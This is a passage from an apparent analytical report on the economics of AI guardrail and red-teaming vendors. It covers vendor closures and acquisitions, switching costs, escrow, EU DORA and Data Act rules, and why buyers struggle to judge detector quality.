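The software around the detector ages too. Cankurt notes that LLM Guard doesn't run on version 3.13 or later of Python, the language its users program in. It also relies on other open-source packages, and when someone finds a security hole in one, each user now has to deal with it alone.

Other programmers can do this kind of repair. LLM Guard's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, and PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes a community fork, a separate copy with its own maintainers. They have closed two known security holes in packages that LLM Guard depends on, fixed a startup fault in the injection scanner, and added support for Python 3.13 and 3.14. They have also added a scanner with at least ten built-in patterns for threats to agents. They don't list any retrained detectors among their improvements.

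A fork will probably have more trouble finding fresh examples of attacks and people to label them than paying for computing. Protect AI wrote that detectors of this type were cheap enough to train that weekly updates might be possible. But it got much of its information from users, whom a fork would first have to attract.

Moving users to a fork seems to be difficult. PyPI (2025) lists a second fork, from the security company Akto, with a release in December 2025. DepScope recorded about 125 downloads of it a week, compared with about 63,000 for the unmaintained original. Programs that install LLM Guard automatically will keep installing the original until somebody changes the package name in their settings, and the people who could do that may not know they have a reason to.

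### Humanloop's closure

Humanloop sold software for managing the instructions that businesses give to language models, testing the results, and monitoring the models in use. In July 2025 it warned customers that it would close, in an email that BillinghamJ posted in *Tell HN*. The company was in the process of selling itself and would shut down its platform on September 8. The website and the connection to customers' own programs would then stop working, and soon afterwards Humanloop would delete all customer data, including backups.

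Weights & Biases names the buyer as Anthropic. Since the platform closed, Anthropic presumably wanted the people who had built it.

Humanloop treated customers fairly well for a company that was shutting down its product, though they had at most ten weeks before the shutdown. It warned them before the sale was public, gave them tools to export their data, offered special arrangements for very large logs, and kept staff available until the last day.

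Within about two days, people from four competitors (Agenta, LangWatch, PromptLayer and Orq.ai) had replied to the post and invited Humanloop's customers to get in touch about moving. This supports the view that having many competing startups protects customers, since comparable products existed and their makers wanted the business.

Weights & Biases made its own offer on August 14, offering to have customers "fully operational in weeks". Those customers had 25 days left, so the move might not have finished in time even by a seller's optimistic estimate. They would also have been moving to a company that had itself just been acquired, although its product survived.

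### WhyLabs' closure and the code it left behind

WhyLabs made observability software. A user in PeerSpot's *What is your primary use case for WhyLabs* describes using it to trace requests across several cooperating agents and record the responses, errors and guardrails. The user writes, "This was my only use case, and then WhyLabs got discontinued."

On January 23, 2025, WhyLabs made its entire platform open source. It kept the hosted service running for existing customers for another 45 days, until March 9. Cankurt's *WhyLabs* says Apple acquired the company that January, and a PeerSpot user gives the same account, but WhyLabs' notice to customers doesn't name a buyer. Toolradar's *WhyLabs* says the company has ceased operations and gives its product an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. Unhappy customers are therefore unlikely to be the reason it closed, and customers can't rely on good reviews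 to tell whether a vendor will last.

The free code wasn't quite complete. Some dashboards draw their charts with Highcharts, a commercial product, so WhyLabs had removed the references to it from the published version. A customer who wants the full platform has to buy a Highcharts licence, run a script that restores the references, and host everything on its own servers. WhyLabs also said that it would not act on bug reports or feature requests, or accept contributions from outside developers, though customers could fix problems in their own copies.

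Few people seem to have taken up the offer. On GitHub, where WhyLabs published the code, the platform has 66 stars (public bookmarks) and whylogs, the company's older data-logging library, has 2,800. Stars are a poor measure of use, and the whylogs count built up over years. Still, the difference makes sense, because adding a library to an existing program is easier than keeping a whole platform running.

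An observability platform without updates is less dangerous than a guardrail without updates, because attackers constantly look for new ways past guardrails. WhyLabs' former customers mainly risk being unable to monitor newer agents that record their activity in formats the old software can't read, and they can test for that in advance.

### SPLX and its next owner

SPLX's customers use a product that has changed owners and may also move to another platform. SPLX started in 2023 and sold automated red-teaming with more than 5,000 attack simulations, according to Techzine's *Zscaler protects the entire AI lifecycle after acquiring SPLX*. SPLX (2025) announced on November 3, 2025 that Zscaler had acquired it. SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025) reports that Zscaler intended to add SPLX's red-teaming, its tools for finding a company's AI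 systems and its governance features to its own security platform.

If CrowdStrike completes its purchases of Dreadnode and Zscaler on schedule, SPLX will have had three owners in little more than two years, and the last of them will already own another red-teaming product. CrowdStrike says it will offer Zscaler's "security for AI" as part of its Falcon platform. That presumably includes whatever Zscaler has built from SPLX, but CrowdStrike may not sell the red-teaming separately. CrowdStrike expects to own Dreadnode at least six months before it could own SPLX, which is probably long enough to connect Dreadnode to Falcon Guardian. It might then add SPLX's simulations to Falcon Guardian as extra tests, or it might decide that SPLX is the better tool and build on that instead.

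An airline that tests its agent with SPLX every month doesn't know whether the tests it wrote for its refund rules will work in another product, or whether next year's results will be comparable with this year's. It also doesn't know whether it will be able to keep using SPLX without buying anything else from CrowdStrike. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, told Otto that other software makers will still be able to build tools that work with its platform, Falcon. That helps an airline that wants to add an outside red-teaming tool to Falcon, but not one that wants SPLX without Falcon.

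### Notice periods and data export

Customers of the three products that stopped were left with quite different things.

| Product | What stopped | Time to move | Data | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | The hosted service | At most 10 weeks | Export tools, then deletion | None offered in the email |
| WhyLabs | The hosted service and all updates | 45 days | Export for enterprise customers with a current subscription | Open source, with a paid component missing |
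| LLM Guard | All updates | No deadline | Already on customers' servers | Open source |

A contract can set a longer notice period. Intel gave users of McAfee's email filter about 15 months, so a rich owner can provide a long one. A startup with three months of cash can promise to run its service for a year, but it can't do so if it fails. Notice clauses are therefore most useful when a solvent buyer takes over a product and wants to retire it.

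The wording also matters. A clause about ending the service would have done nothing for LLM Guard's users, even if they had been paying customers, because there was no service to switch off. The airline needs its vendor to promise a warning when it stops updating the detectors or moves most of the people who update them to other work. For a tool such as SPLX, the airline could also ask for the right to cancel without penalty if the vendor gets a new owner.

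Data export deserves more attention than customers usually give it when choosing a vendor, because old records can become evidence. The tribunal ruled on Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada more than a year after his conversation with the airline's chatbot. If a vendor holding an airline's only record of such a conversation had closed in the meantime, the airline would have had a few weeks to retrieve the record before the vendor deleted it. WhyLabs limited exports to enterprise customers, so a smaller customer may not have had even that chance. Regular copies to the airline's own storage would avoid the problem without any negotiation with a closing vendor.

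The most valuable records to keep from a guardrail are the messages it blocked, the attacks it missed, and the harmless messages it stopped by mistake. An airline that has saved a few thousand of these can run them through a possible replacement in an afternoon and see whether it handles the airline's traffic better than the old guardrail did, but the airline can't export what the old detector learned from other customers.

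### Open-source licences and source-code escrow

An open-source licence doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the software, and LLM Guard's licence states that the software comes "as is", without warranty. Such a licence also covers only what the vendor published, so users of the free LLM Guard had no right to the more accurate detectors that Protect AI planned for paying customers. Anyone who depends on an open-source guardrail should at least keep a private copy of its detection models, since these often sit on a public site that the vendor controls.

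For software that isn't open source, a customer can ask for source-code escrow. The vendor deposits its code with an independent company, which releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, typically bankruptcy or a failure to provide the promised support. A sale to another company usually isn't a specified event, so an airline with an ordinary escrow agreement might get nothing if a platform company bought its guardrail vendor and let the product decline. To cover that case, the contract has to list the end of detector updates as a release event.

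Escrow suits software that does a fixed job. If the maker of a payroll program fails, a customer with the code can keep paying its staff and hire a programmer when the tax rules change. For a guardrail, the code may be the least important part. To keep one running, a customer would also need the trained detection models, their training data, retraining instructions, and the server configuration. Each deposit goes out of date when the vendor releases a new model. The training data may also include messages from other customers, which the vendor probably has no right to hand over.

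WhyLabs released to everyone the code that an escrow company would have released to only a few customers, so its case is a rough test of how useful code is without the people who wrote it. Customers got a working platform, minus a commercial component, and had to supply their own staff.

Escrow is a weak remedy because of the cost of the staff needed to maintain the code. Suppose a guardrail vendor has 50 customers and spends $80,000 a year on each to keep its detectors current, or $4 million in total. Most of that work doesn't shrink when customers leave, because a new kind of attack takes about as much effort to study for one customer as for 50. If the vendor fails and one customer takes over the code, that customer has to do all the work itself. Even if it could manage with a quarter of the original team, it would pay $1 million a year, over 12 times the $80,000 the vendor spent on it.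 It would also see only the attacks on its own agent, whereas the vendor saw attacks on all 50 customers.

Ten former customers who pooled their money and their records could bring the cost down to $100,000 each. They would need to agree to this before the vendor failed, because its engineers would soon find other jobs. Escrow is still useful to a large company that could hire some of those engineers, and it can keep the tool running normally for a few months while a customer looks for a replacement. But escrowed code that nobody maintains is no better than an archived repository, as Ben said of private forks of LLM Guard.

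### A second supplier

An airline can avoid some of these problems by having a second guardrail ready before it needs one, and it could run both all the time. If each misses 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses only 4%. Their mistakes are probably related, though, since many vendors train on the same public collections of attacks. And if each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, the pair blocks nearly 4%, which passengers with ordinary questions will notice.

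Extra checks also take time. Each of LLM Guard's model-based scanners adds between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, according to Ben. Fiddler gives a figure of under 80 milliseconds for its own, CBINEWS reports, so adding a second guardrail is more practical with some products than with others.

A cheaper arrangement is to keep the second guardrail on standby and send it a small sample of traffic, so that the airline's staff know it works and roughly how it compares with the first. The guardrail that comes with the airline's cloud service or AI model could serve as the standby at little cost. It may be worse at enforcing the airline's own rules, but it would be much better than having no guardrail for a few weeks.

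A backup gives less protection if one company buys both suppliers. An airline that used SPLX for red-teaming and kept Dreadnode as a backup would have had two separate startups as suppliers in 2025, but could have only one supplier by early 2028. Customers therefore need to check who owns the backup as well as the main supplier.

### Exit plans under the EU's resilience law

Since January 17, 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies to plan how they would leave certain technology suppliers without disrupting their business. The requirement covers every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. For each one, the company must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data, and test and review the plan.

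Under DORA, the contract must also require the supplier to return the customer's data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also agree to keep providing the service during a transition period. A bankrupt startup may be unable to meet these obligations, so the bank still needs an alternative that doesn't depend on its old supplier.

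DORA's biggest advantage over an ordinary notice clause is that it requires exit plans to consider a decline in a service's quality as well as its failure. That covers a guardrail whose new owner keeps the servers running but stops retraining the detectors. However, the bank must detect the decline itself before it can act. The strictest rules may not apply to every AI tool. A guardrail on an agent that moves customers' money would probably support a critical or important function, while one on a chatbot that gives branch opening hours probably wouldn't.

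DORA doesn't cover airlines, but an airline can ask for similar terms. Any startup that sells guardrails to European banks has had to prepare for such requests, so it should easily be able to offer other customers the same contract. A free library such as LLM Guard comes with no supply contract, so the customer has to write the whole plan itself.

Such a plan needs a date or event that triggers it. An airline might decide to look for a replacement whenever a guardrail goes six months without a new release. Under that rule, an airline using LLM Guard would have started looking in February 2025, before Palo Alto agreed to buy Protect AI, and again in November 2025, nearly eight months before the repository became read-only.

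## How hard it is to change vendors

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to its current vendor and would have to repeat it for a new one. A customer is locked in when these costs keep it with a vendor it would otherwise leave. With AI safety tools, most of the investment is staff time. How much of that work an airline has to repeat when it replaces its guardrail depends on how it installed the old one.

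### Four ways to install a guardrail

The airline can build a guardrail into its agent as a library, as LLM Guard's users did. Its programmers add a line of code wherever the agent receives or sends text, using the vendor's function names and result format. To change vendors, they have to find and rewrite every such line. That might take an afternoon if they sent all the checks through one function of their own, or weeks if they scattered them across the program.

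A gateway, which routes the agent's traffic to the model, is easier to replace, at least at first. Many gateways accept requests in the format OpenAI's own service uses, so the airline may only need to change an address and an access key. But gateways tend to take on more functions over time. After two years, the same gateway may hold the keys to every model the airline uses, cap each department's spending and choose which model answers which question. The airline would then have to replace all of these functions to change vendors. If Care is right that prompt-injection detection will move into gateways, this kind of lock-in will become more common.

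Security companies also install a program, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon, on each laptop and server. They call it an agent, but this section calls it a sensor to avoid confusion with AI agents. Replacing a sensor on thousands of machines can take months. Because the sensor also stops ordinary malware, hardly any airline would replace it for AI protection alone. An airline would more likely keep the sensor and buy a second tool.

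A guardrail that comes with the model provider's service takes the least effort to install, often just a few settings. But if it works only with that provider's models, the airline can't change models without also changing the guardrail. If the new agent then misbehaves, staff can't easily tell which change caused the problem. AWS avoids this by letting customers apply its guardrail to models hosted elsewhere, but they still depend on AWS.

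| Installation | Connections to rebuild | Rules and thresholds | Logs and test history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Every call in the agent's code | Rewrite and reset | Usually on the airline's own servers |
| Gateway | Address and keys, plus any other jobs it does | Rewrite and reset | Export from the vendor if it hosts the gateway |
| Sensor | Software on every machine | Separate from wider security policies, then rewrite | Separate from other security records |
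| Model provider's feature | Few, unless the model changes too | Rewrite and reset | Export from the provider's cloud |

Resetting the threshold, the score above which a detector blocks a message, takes more work than changing a single number. Vendors score messages on different scales, so at 0.7 the old guardrail might block 2% of harmless messages and the new one 8%. The airline has to find the right threshold again by trial and error, and until it does, the new guardrail will either block passengers with ordinary questions or let attacks through.

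Test histories hardly transfer between vendors. If the old red-teaming tool broke the agent in 4% of attempts and the new one breaks it in 9%, the agent may have become weaker or the new attacks may be better. Running both tools once on the same version of the agent would separate the two explanations, but the airline has to do that before it loses access to the old tool.

### When moving is worth the cost

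A customer gains by moving only if the benefits, discounted because later money is worth less than money now, exceed the cost of the move:

g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)ᵀ > S

Here g is the yearly gain from the new tool, r is the discount rate, T is the number of years the gain lasts and S is the switching cost. All the figures that follow are invented. The airline pays $100,000 a year for its guardrail. A rival charges $80,000 and would prevent another $30,000 a year in wrong refunds and staff time, so g is $50,000. Moving would cost $110,000:

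- $40,000 to rewrite rules and reset thresholds
- $25,000 to change connections and retest the agent
- $25,000 for legal, security and purchasing reviews
- $20,000 for three months of the new guardrail while the old one still runs

At a discount rate of 10%, the airline should change vendors if the gains last three years, which makes them worth about $124,000, but not if they last only two years and are worth $87,000.

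Vendor churn makes switching less attractive. If the rival has a 20% chance each year of closing or being sold, and the gain ends when that happens, the expected gain over three years falls to about $82,000. The airline then stays with a worse, more expensive guardrail because it doesn't trust the better one to last. This estimate is somewhat unfair to the rival, since some products survive a sale. The airline's current vendor may also close, and then the airline will have to pay most of the $110,000 anyway.

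Farrell and Klemperer (2006) use a two-period model in *Coordination and Lock-In* to show how much a vendor can charge a customer in this position. Suppose any vendor spends $80,000 a year serving the airline. In the second year, the current vendor can charge just under $190,000, because even if a rival charged only its costs, the airline would still have to pay $110,000 in moving expenses. Vendors know this in advance, so they compete for the contract by cutting the first year's price, in theory to minus $30,000. A free first year with free installation would come close. The airline pays $160,000 over the two years, the same as if moving cost nothing.

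Farrell and Klemperer don't expect real markets to work this well. Their model assumes that customers know the quality of every product, but buyers of guardrails don't. Klemperer adds that switching costs raise profits and leave society worse off in most theoretical models, though he found little convincing evidence from real markets. A guardrail vendor can also exploit a captive customer by retraining the detector less often while keeping the price the same.

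Farrell and Klemperer do cite one study of a similar kind of purchase, Greenstein (1993), which looked at how American federal agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. Agencies tended to go back to the vendor they already had, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons that vendor might suit them. A mainframe is much harder to replace than a guardrail, so the study is better evidence that professional buyers get locked in than of how severe lock-in will be for AI tools.

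### Protection added to an existing contract

A platform company can offer AI protection to customers who have already approved it as a supplier. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* argues that the hardest step in selling business software is often getting a new purchase through legal review, vendor approval and budgeting. A bank that already uses Cisco might add Cisco's AI protection in "one renewal conversation." Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, gives no figures for how often this decides a sale. The claim is still plausible, and platform companies have many existing customers. Check Point has more than 100,000 organisations as customers, according to Sacra's *Incumbents Bundling AI Security*.

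The cost of the review can lead the airline to choose its platform company even when the specialist offers better value. Suppose the airline has no guardrail yet. Its platform company would add one for $60,000 a year, while a specialist's would cost $80,000 a year plus the $25,000 review. In a one-year contract, the specialist's tool has to be worth at least $45,000 more than the platform's. In a three-year contract, the review adds only about $8,000 a year, so the tool has to be worth about $28,000 a year more. Specialists therefore need long contracts to compete with bundles, but customers who worry about churn want short ones.

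Bundling helps the customer as well as the seller, because the customer avoids reviews that take up skilled people's time. If an airline's purchasing department needs six months to approve a startup, the airline might run its agent unprotected until then, or it could turn on the platform's guardrail this week.

The harm comes later, if the platform's bill doesn't fall when the airline drops the guardrail. The airline then saves nothing by dropping it, so a rival has to be worth its full $80,000 a year plus the cost of moving. Forrester advises security chiefs to ask whether AI protection will be "bundled or sold separately" and to press for clear terms on support and price. If the contract listed a separate price, the airline would at least know what it could save.

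Bundling may also reduce variety. Farrell and Klemperer explain that "shopping costs", the expense of buying from several suppliers at once, push each company to offer a full range similar to its competitors'. Cisco, Check Point and SentinelOne have each combined red-teaming with runtime controls. A startup that does only one of these well finds it harder to enter the market, even if it does it better than any bundle.

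### Shared formats, test labels and interfaces

If the airline's agent records its activity in OpenTelemetry's format, the airline can send the same traces to two observability tools and compare them for a month, with little new code. OpenTelemetry is probably the most useful shared standard for switching vendors, even though its field names are still changing. But it covers only the raw records. Dashboards, alerts and staff notes on past failures stay in the old tool unless the vendor offers a way to export them, and even then the new tool may have nowhere to put them.

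OWASP publishes a numbered list of ten main risks for applications built on language models, and many red-teaming tools label their results with it. The labels let a buyer check whether two tools test for the same kinds of problem, but the scores aren't comparable because each vendor writes its own attacks for each risk. The numbering also changes between editions. LLM06 meant disclosure of sensitive information in the first edition, but in the 2025 edition it means excessive agency, which is giving an AI system more power than it needs. An airline that kept only the codes could later mistake a fall in data leaks for a fall in unauthorised refunds.

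Open interfaces make it easier to connect a new vendor's product, as the common request format does for gateways. Rules are harder to move because vendors have no widely used common format for an instruction such as "refuse refunds above $400 unless a member of staff approves." The airline can get around this by keeping its rules in plain language and using the messages it has saved from the old guardrail to adjust the new one.

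These habits might cut the cost of rules and thresholds from $40,000 to $15,000, and the cost of connections and retesting from $25,000 to $10,000. The reviews and the three months of overlap would cost as much as before, bringing the whole move to $70,000. That is less than the $82,000 expected gain from the rival with a 20% exit rate, so the airline could now justify the risk of switching to it.

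### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, sets out the timetable. The vendor can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete its part of the switch while keeping the service running, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. The customer can extend this period once, and afterwards has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Humanloop's customers would have welcomed these terms, but the timetable starts when a customer decides to leave, so Humanloop's decision to close would not have triggered it.

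The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers software sold as an online service if customers can start it on demand, with little involvement from the vendor, and adjust how much they use. On that reading, it covers most hosted guardrails, gateways and observability platforms sold to customers in the EU. It doesn't cover a library running on the customer's own servers, because there is no hosted service to leave, and it probably doesn't cover red-teaming by a vendor's staff. Free plans are covered, but temporary test versions aren't, and vendors of custom-built tools are exempt from some duties, including the ban on switching charges.

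Some vendors want a narrower reading of the EU Data Act. *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025), from the startup association France Digitale, argues that the Act should not cover online software companies that operate independently of cloud infrastructure providers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, calls the scope "genuinely contested" and finds it unclear whether the Act lets a customer end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data.

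Even where the Act clearly applies, it requires less of software vendors than of companies that rent out servers and storage, which must help the customer get equivalent results from the new provider. A software vendor only has to offer open interfaces free of charge and export data in a structured, machine-readable form. The European Commission counts configuration settings among the "digital assets" a customer may take with them, which should include the airline's rules and thresholds, but the old vendor doesn't have to make them work in the new guardrail.

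The Act also lets vendors withhold trade secrets, which would normally include the trained detectors, and data whose export would expose the service to attack. The second exception could matter a good deal for security tools, because a vendor might argue that the score it gave each blocked message would help attackers evade the detector. The Act entitles the airline to a list of what it can export, and the airline should ask for it before signing.

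From January 12, 2027, vendors can no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring data out. Until then, they can charge only their own costs. The ban will save customers with huge databases a lot of money, but a guardrail's records are small. A million five-kilobyte conversations take up five gigabytes, which would cost about 50 cents to transfer at ten cents a gigabyte. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists the costs that remain, such as engineers to test and reconnect applications, payments to two providers during the move, and work to rebuild features the new service lacks. These costs make up most of the airline's $110,000.

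The rules may change again. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes cloud switching as one of the two most important disputes for business. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on October 21, 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). None of the amendments is law yet, because the Council and Parliament must then negotiate.

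The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the switching rules currently make no exception for small vendors. The compromise text that Greenberg Traurig analysed would exempt small and medium-sized software vendors from most of the switching duties, but not from the ban on charges, for contracts signed on or before September 12, 2025. This would make little difference to AI safety tooling, because many of the vendors were founded after that date and a three-year contract signed just before it would end in 2028.

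### Easy switching and a small vendor's income

The right to leave on two months' notice protects the airline but makes its vendor's income harder to predict. Suppose the guardrail vendor from the escrow example, with 50 customers and mostly fixed costs of $4 million a year, charges each customer $100,000. It makes a profit of $1 million, but loses money if more than ten customers leave. If its customers could leave on two months' notice, it could lose them all within a few months, whereas staggered three-year contracts would let only about a third leave in any one year.

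Prepaid contracts add to the risk. PYMNTS reports that vendors covered by the Act have to prepare for refunds when a customer leaves before using everything it paid for. If the airline had paid $240,000 for three years and left after one, it might ask for $160,000 back, and a startup could already have spent that on engineers. If customers then heard a rumour that the vendor was short of money, they might rush to claim refunds while it could still pay, and those claims could leave it short of money even if the rumour was false. Investors who want $3 million in recurring revenue before a Series A will also value that revenue less if customers can easily leave.

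Yet small vendors have more to gain from easy switching than large ones do. If a tenth of the customers in a market of 1,000 change vendor each year, a startup with 20 customers loses two and can compete for the other 98. It grows if it wins three of them. A vendor with 500 customers loses 50 and has only 50 others to win. Klemperer also concludes that switching costs hamper newcomers that need other firms' customers but help those that sell to first-time buyers, because established firms keep prices high to profit from the customers they already have. Many companies are still buying their first guardrail, so startups can grow for now even if switching is hard. They will need easier switching once most companies have one.

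An early termination penalty can give a vendor some security. The Act already allows proportionate penalties, and the proposed amendments would make this more explicit. But a penalty is also a switching cost. If the airline owed its old vendor $20,000 for leaving early, the move would cost $90,000 instead of $70,000. That is more than the $82,000 it expected to gain, so it would stay. The airline could instead agree to a penalty that lapses if the vendor goes six months without updating its detectors. The vendor could then rely on the income as long as it kept them updated. Customers can base their exit terms on the standard clauses in the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, but they would have to add the condition about detectors themselves.

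## Whether buyers can tell if the protection works

Easier switching helps the airline only if it can tell which guardrail is better. Otherwise it could spend $70,000 on switching and end up with worse protection. Security economists have argued for two decades about why buyers find it so hard to tell which product is better, and particularly about whether sellers know much more than buyers.

### When only the seller knows the quality

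In the lemons model, buyers who can't tell good products from weak ones offer what the average product is worth, which can drive careful vendors out. Suppose half the guardrails on sale are worth $100,000 a year to an airline, half are worth $20,000, and a good one costs $70,000 a year to provide. The airline offers the average, $60,000, which is less than a good guardrail costs to provide, so the careful vendors leave and the price falls to $20,000.

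The airline and the careful vendor both lose, because they would both have gained from any price between $70,000 and $100,000. The careless vendors are worse off too. If a weak guardrail costs $10,000 to provide, their profit per customer fell from $50,000 to $10,000 when good products stopped holding up the average price. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a similar example about used cars, which Anderson and Moore used to explain why information security works badly as a market.

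The original model has a bleaker result. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, let quality vary continuously and showed that trade can stop altogether. In terms of guardrails, suppose vendors' costs are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and every guardrail is worth 50% more to the airline than it costs to provide. At a price of $60,000, only vendors with costs below $60,000 will sell. Their average cost is $30,000, so their guardrails are worth $45,000 on average, and the airline won't pay $60,000 for that. If the price drops to $45,000, the best of the remaining vendors leave and the average value falls to $33,750. For any price p,

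average value = 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

At any price, the airline would pay more than the average guardrail on offer at that price was worth to it, so it would not buy, even though every guardrail is worth more to the airline than it costs to produce.

Guardrails sell, so buyers must know something about them or think they do. Akerlof expected guarantees, brand names and licences to develop in markets like this. A brand gives customers a way to retaliate, since a disappointed buyer can stop buying the company's other products too. That favors platform companies, which sell more products and so have more sales to lose. But customers can retaliate only if they find out the guardrail failed.

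### When the seller doesn't know either

Ian Grigg, who writes about financial cryptography, argues in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) that the lemons model overestimates what vendors know, and that a buyer's ignorance doesn't imply that the seller is any better informed. He compares a gate with a burglar alarm. The owner can kick the gate to see whether it holds, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can easily test whether the alarm will reduce burglaries. Pressing the test button shows only that it makes a noise, and hiring a burglar would test it against only one burglar.

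He sets out what both sides would need to know. If an attack costs C and has probability p, a tool that cuts the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s has a benefit of

B = Cp(S + s − sS)

Suppose a successful attack on the airline's agent would cost $2 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A guardrail that cuts the cost by 20% and the probability by 50% is worth $60,000 a year. If it still cuts the cost by 20% but cuts the probability by only 10%, it is worth $28,000. Nobody can observe how much a guardrail cuts the probability, because attackers choose their methods in response to the defenses they meet.

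Buyers who can't tell whether a security product works copy one another. When one airline suffers a breach, for example, its competitors can reassure their customers by pointing to a product the victim lacked. An airline that owns the same products as everyone else is safe from that criticism, whether or not the products work. Grigg calls such products "silver bullets" and the shared set "best practices". It is hard to add a new product to the set because every company would have to pay for it, and companies rarely drop a useless one because none wants to be first.

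The two theories lead to different remedies. If vendors know how well their products work, a law or a large customer could make them disclose it, but if they don't know, somebody has to produce the information. Grigg recommends sharing records of actual attacks. He credits a 2002 California law with exposing breaches that businesses had previously kept quiet, because it made them notify people whose data they had lost.

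Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses Forrester research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of incidents varied widely between companies. Grigg concedes there that this evidence of buyers' ignorance fits either theory.

Each theory holds for different facts about AI guardrails. A vendor knows how many people retrain its detector, how old the training data is and which failures customers have reported, but it doesn't know how well the detector will handle new attacks. The airline should therefore demand that the vendor disclose how it maintains the detector, but rely on outside tests to judge how well it works.

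### What security chiefs said in 2020

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), by the consultant Joseph Hubback, gives the most detailed account of how buyers behave. It draws on more than 100 interviews and blames economics for the failures of security technology. It reports that 90% of the interviewees saw a problem with how well the technology works, and about two thirds proposed independent, transparent assessment as the solution.

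The percentages are weak evidence. Hubback chose interviewees for their expertise, about half were heads of security, and most were based in Britain or the United States. Every interviewee who saw a problem agreed that its causes were economic, but only after he suggested it. Garrison Technology, which funded the study, also had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Hubback wants private companies to move towards the deeper testing that secure government agencies use, and he names Garrison among the vendors that already sell to those agencies. He discloses the funding and says he kept editorial control.

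The interviewees' accounts of their own habits are more convincing because they are unflattering. None could cite a common definition of effectiveness. More than half of the security chiefs mentioned peer advice as a key part of their decisions, while only about a fifth mentioned testing a product by trying to break into it. One chief technology officer guessed that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19% look into it, and 1% run a full set of tests. If he is roughly right, much peer advice comes from people who haven't tested the product either.

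The founder of a technology assessment company told Hubback that products start to get worse once key employees can sell their shares, because the talented ones leave. This is one person's impression, but someone who tests products year after year is well placed to form it. It bears on acquisitions because it suggests that F5 was sensible to set aside shares for Zenity's staff.

Cost is the main obstacle to trusted testing. A telecoms security chief told Debate Security that each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose a trusted test costs $300,000 and lets the careful vendor charge $100,000 instead of leaving the market. It then gains $30,000 per customer, so it needs ten customers to recover the cost in a year. A startup with five customers would lose money on the test even if its guardrail were the best on sale, and it would soon need another test because the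 guardrail keeps changing.

Most interviewees thought that vendors should pay for assessments and spread the cost over their customers, perhaps with a cheaper, shallower assessment for new companies. But being paid by vendors would give assessors a reason to be lenient, which is also the main worry about paid compliance audits such as those arranged by the startup Delve.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

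*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better buyers would choose if they had more information, which interviews can't show. In the online experiment, 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned after each decision whether it was right.

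Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score. All the good systems scored well on it, but so did a third of the bad ones. A final group, which faced nine bad systems, also saw a second score, and the two scores together were enough to identify the good system with certainty.

People who saw only names learned very little over 30 rounds. They used the AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. People who saw accuracy scores used the AI about as often but picked better systems. Out of every ten answers, they got about 1.2 more right than the names-only group when there were three bad systems, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine bad systems, there was no clear gain.

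The scores stopped helping because most of the systems that scored well were bad. With three bad systems in the pool, only one of the eight high scorers is bad, but with nine, three of the four high scorers are. Someone who picks a high scorer at random from the second pool will get the right answer about 34% of the time, while earlier research suggests that people get 50% to 60% right on their own at these tasks. An imperfect public test of guardrails could therefore be quite useful if most of the products that pass it are good, but misleading if the market is already full of weak products that have been adapted to pass.

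The final group could see exactly which system was good, yet used it for only 58% of their decisions, so full disclosure may not solve the problem. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI may explain why they didn't use it more.

The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it doesn't test whether careful vendors leave the market. Its participants were members of the public spending small sums, and an airline's security team should do better. But the participants had a large advantage over that team because they found out immediately whenever an AI system made a mistake.

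### How a 99% detector can be wrong 99% of the time

Accurate figures can mislead a buyer too. Suppose a vendor truthfully reports that its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If the airline's agent receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, the detector catches 99 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real.

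If the guardrail blocks whatever it flags, it turns away about 100 honest passengers for every attack it stops. If staff instead spend two minutes checking each alarm, they need about 337 hours. They will probably start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly, and the 99 real attacks will then get through as well.

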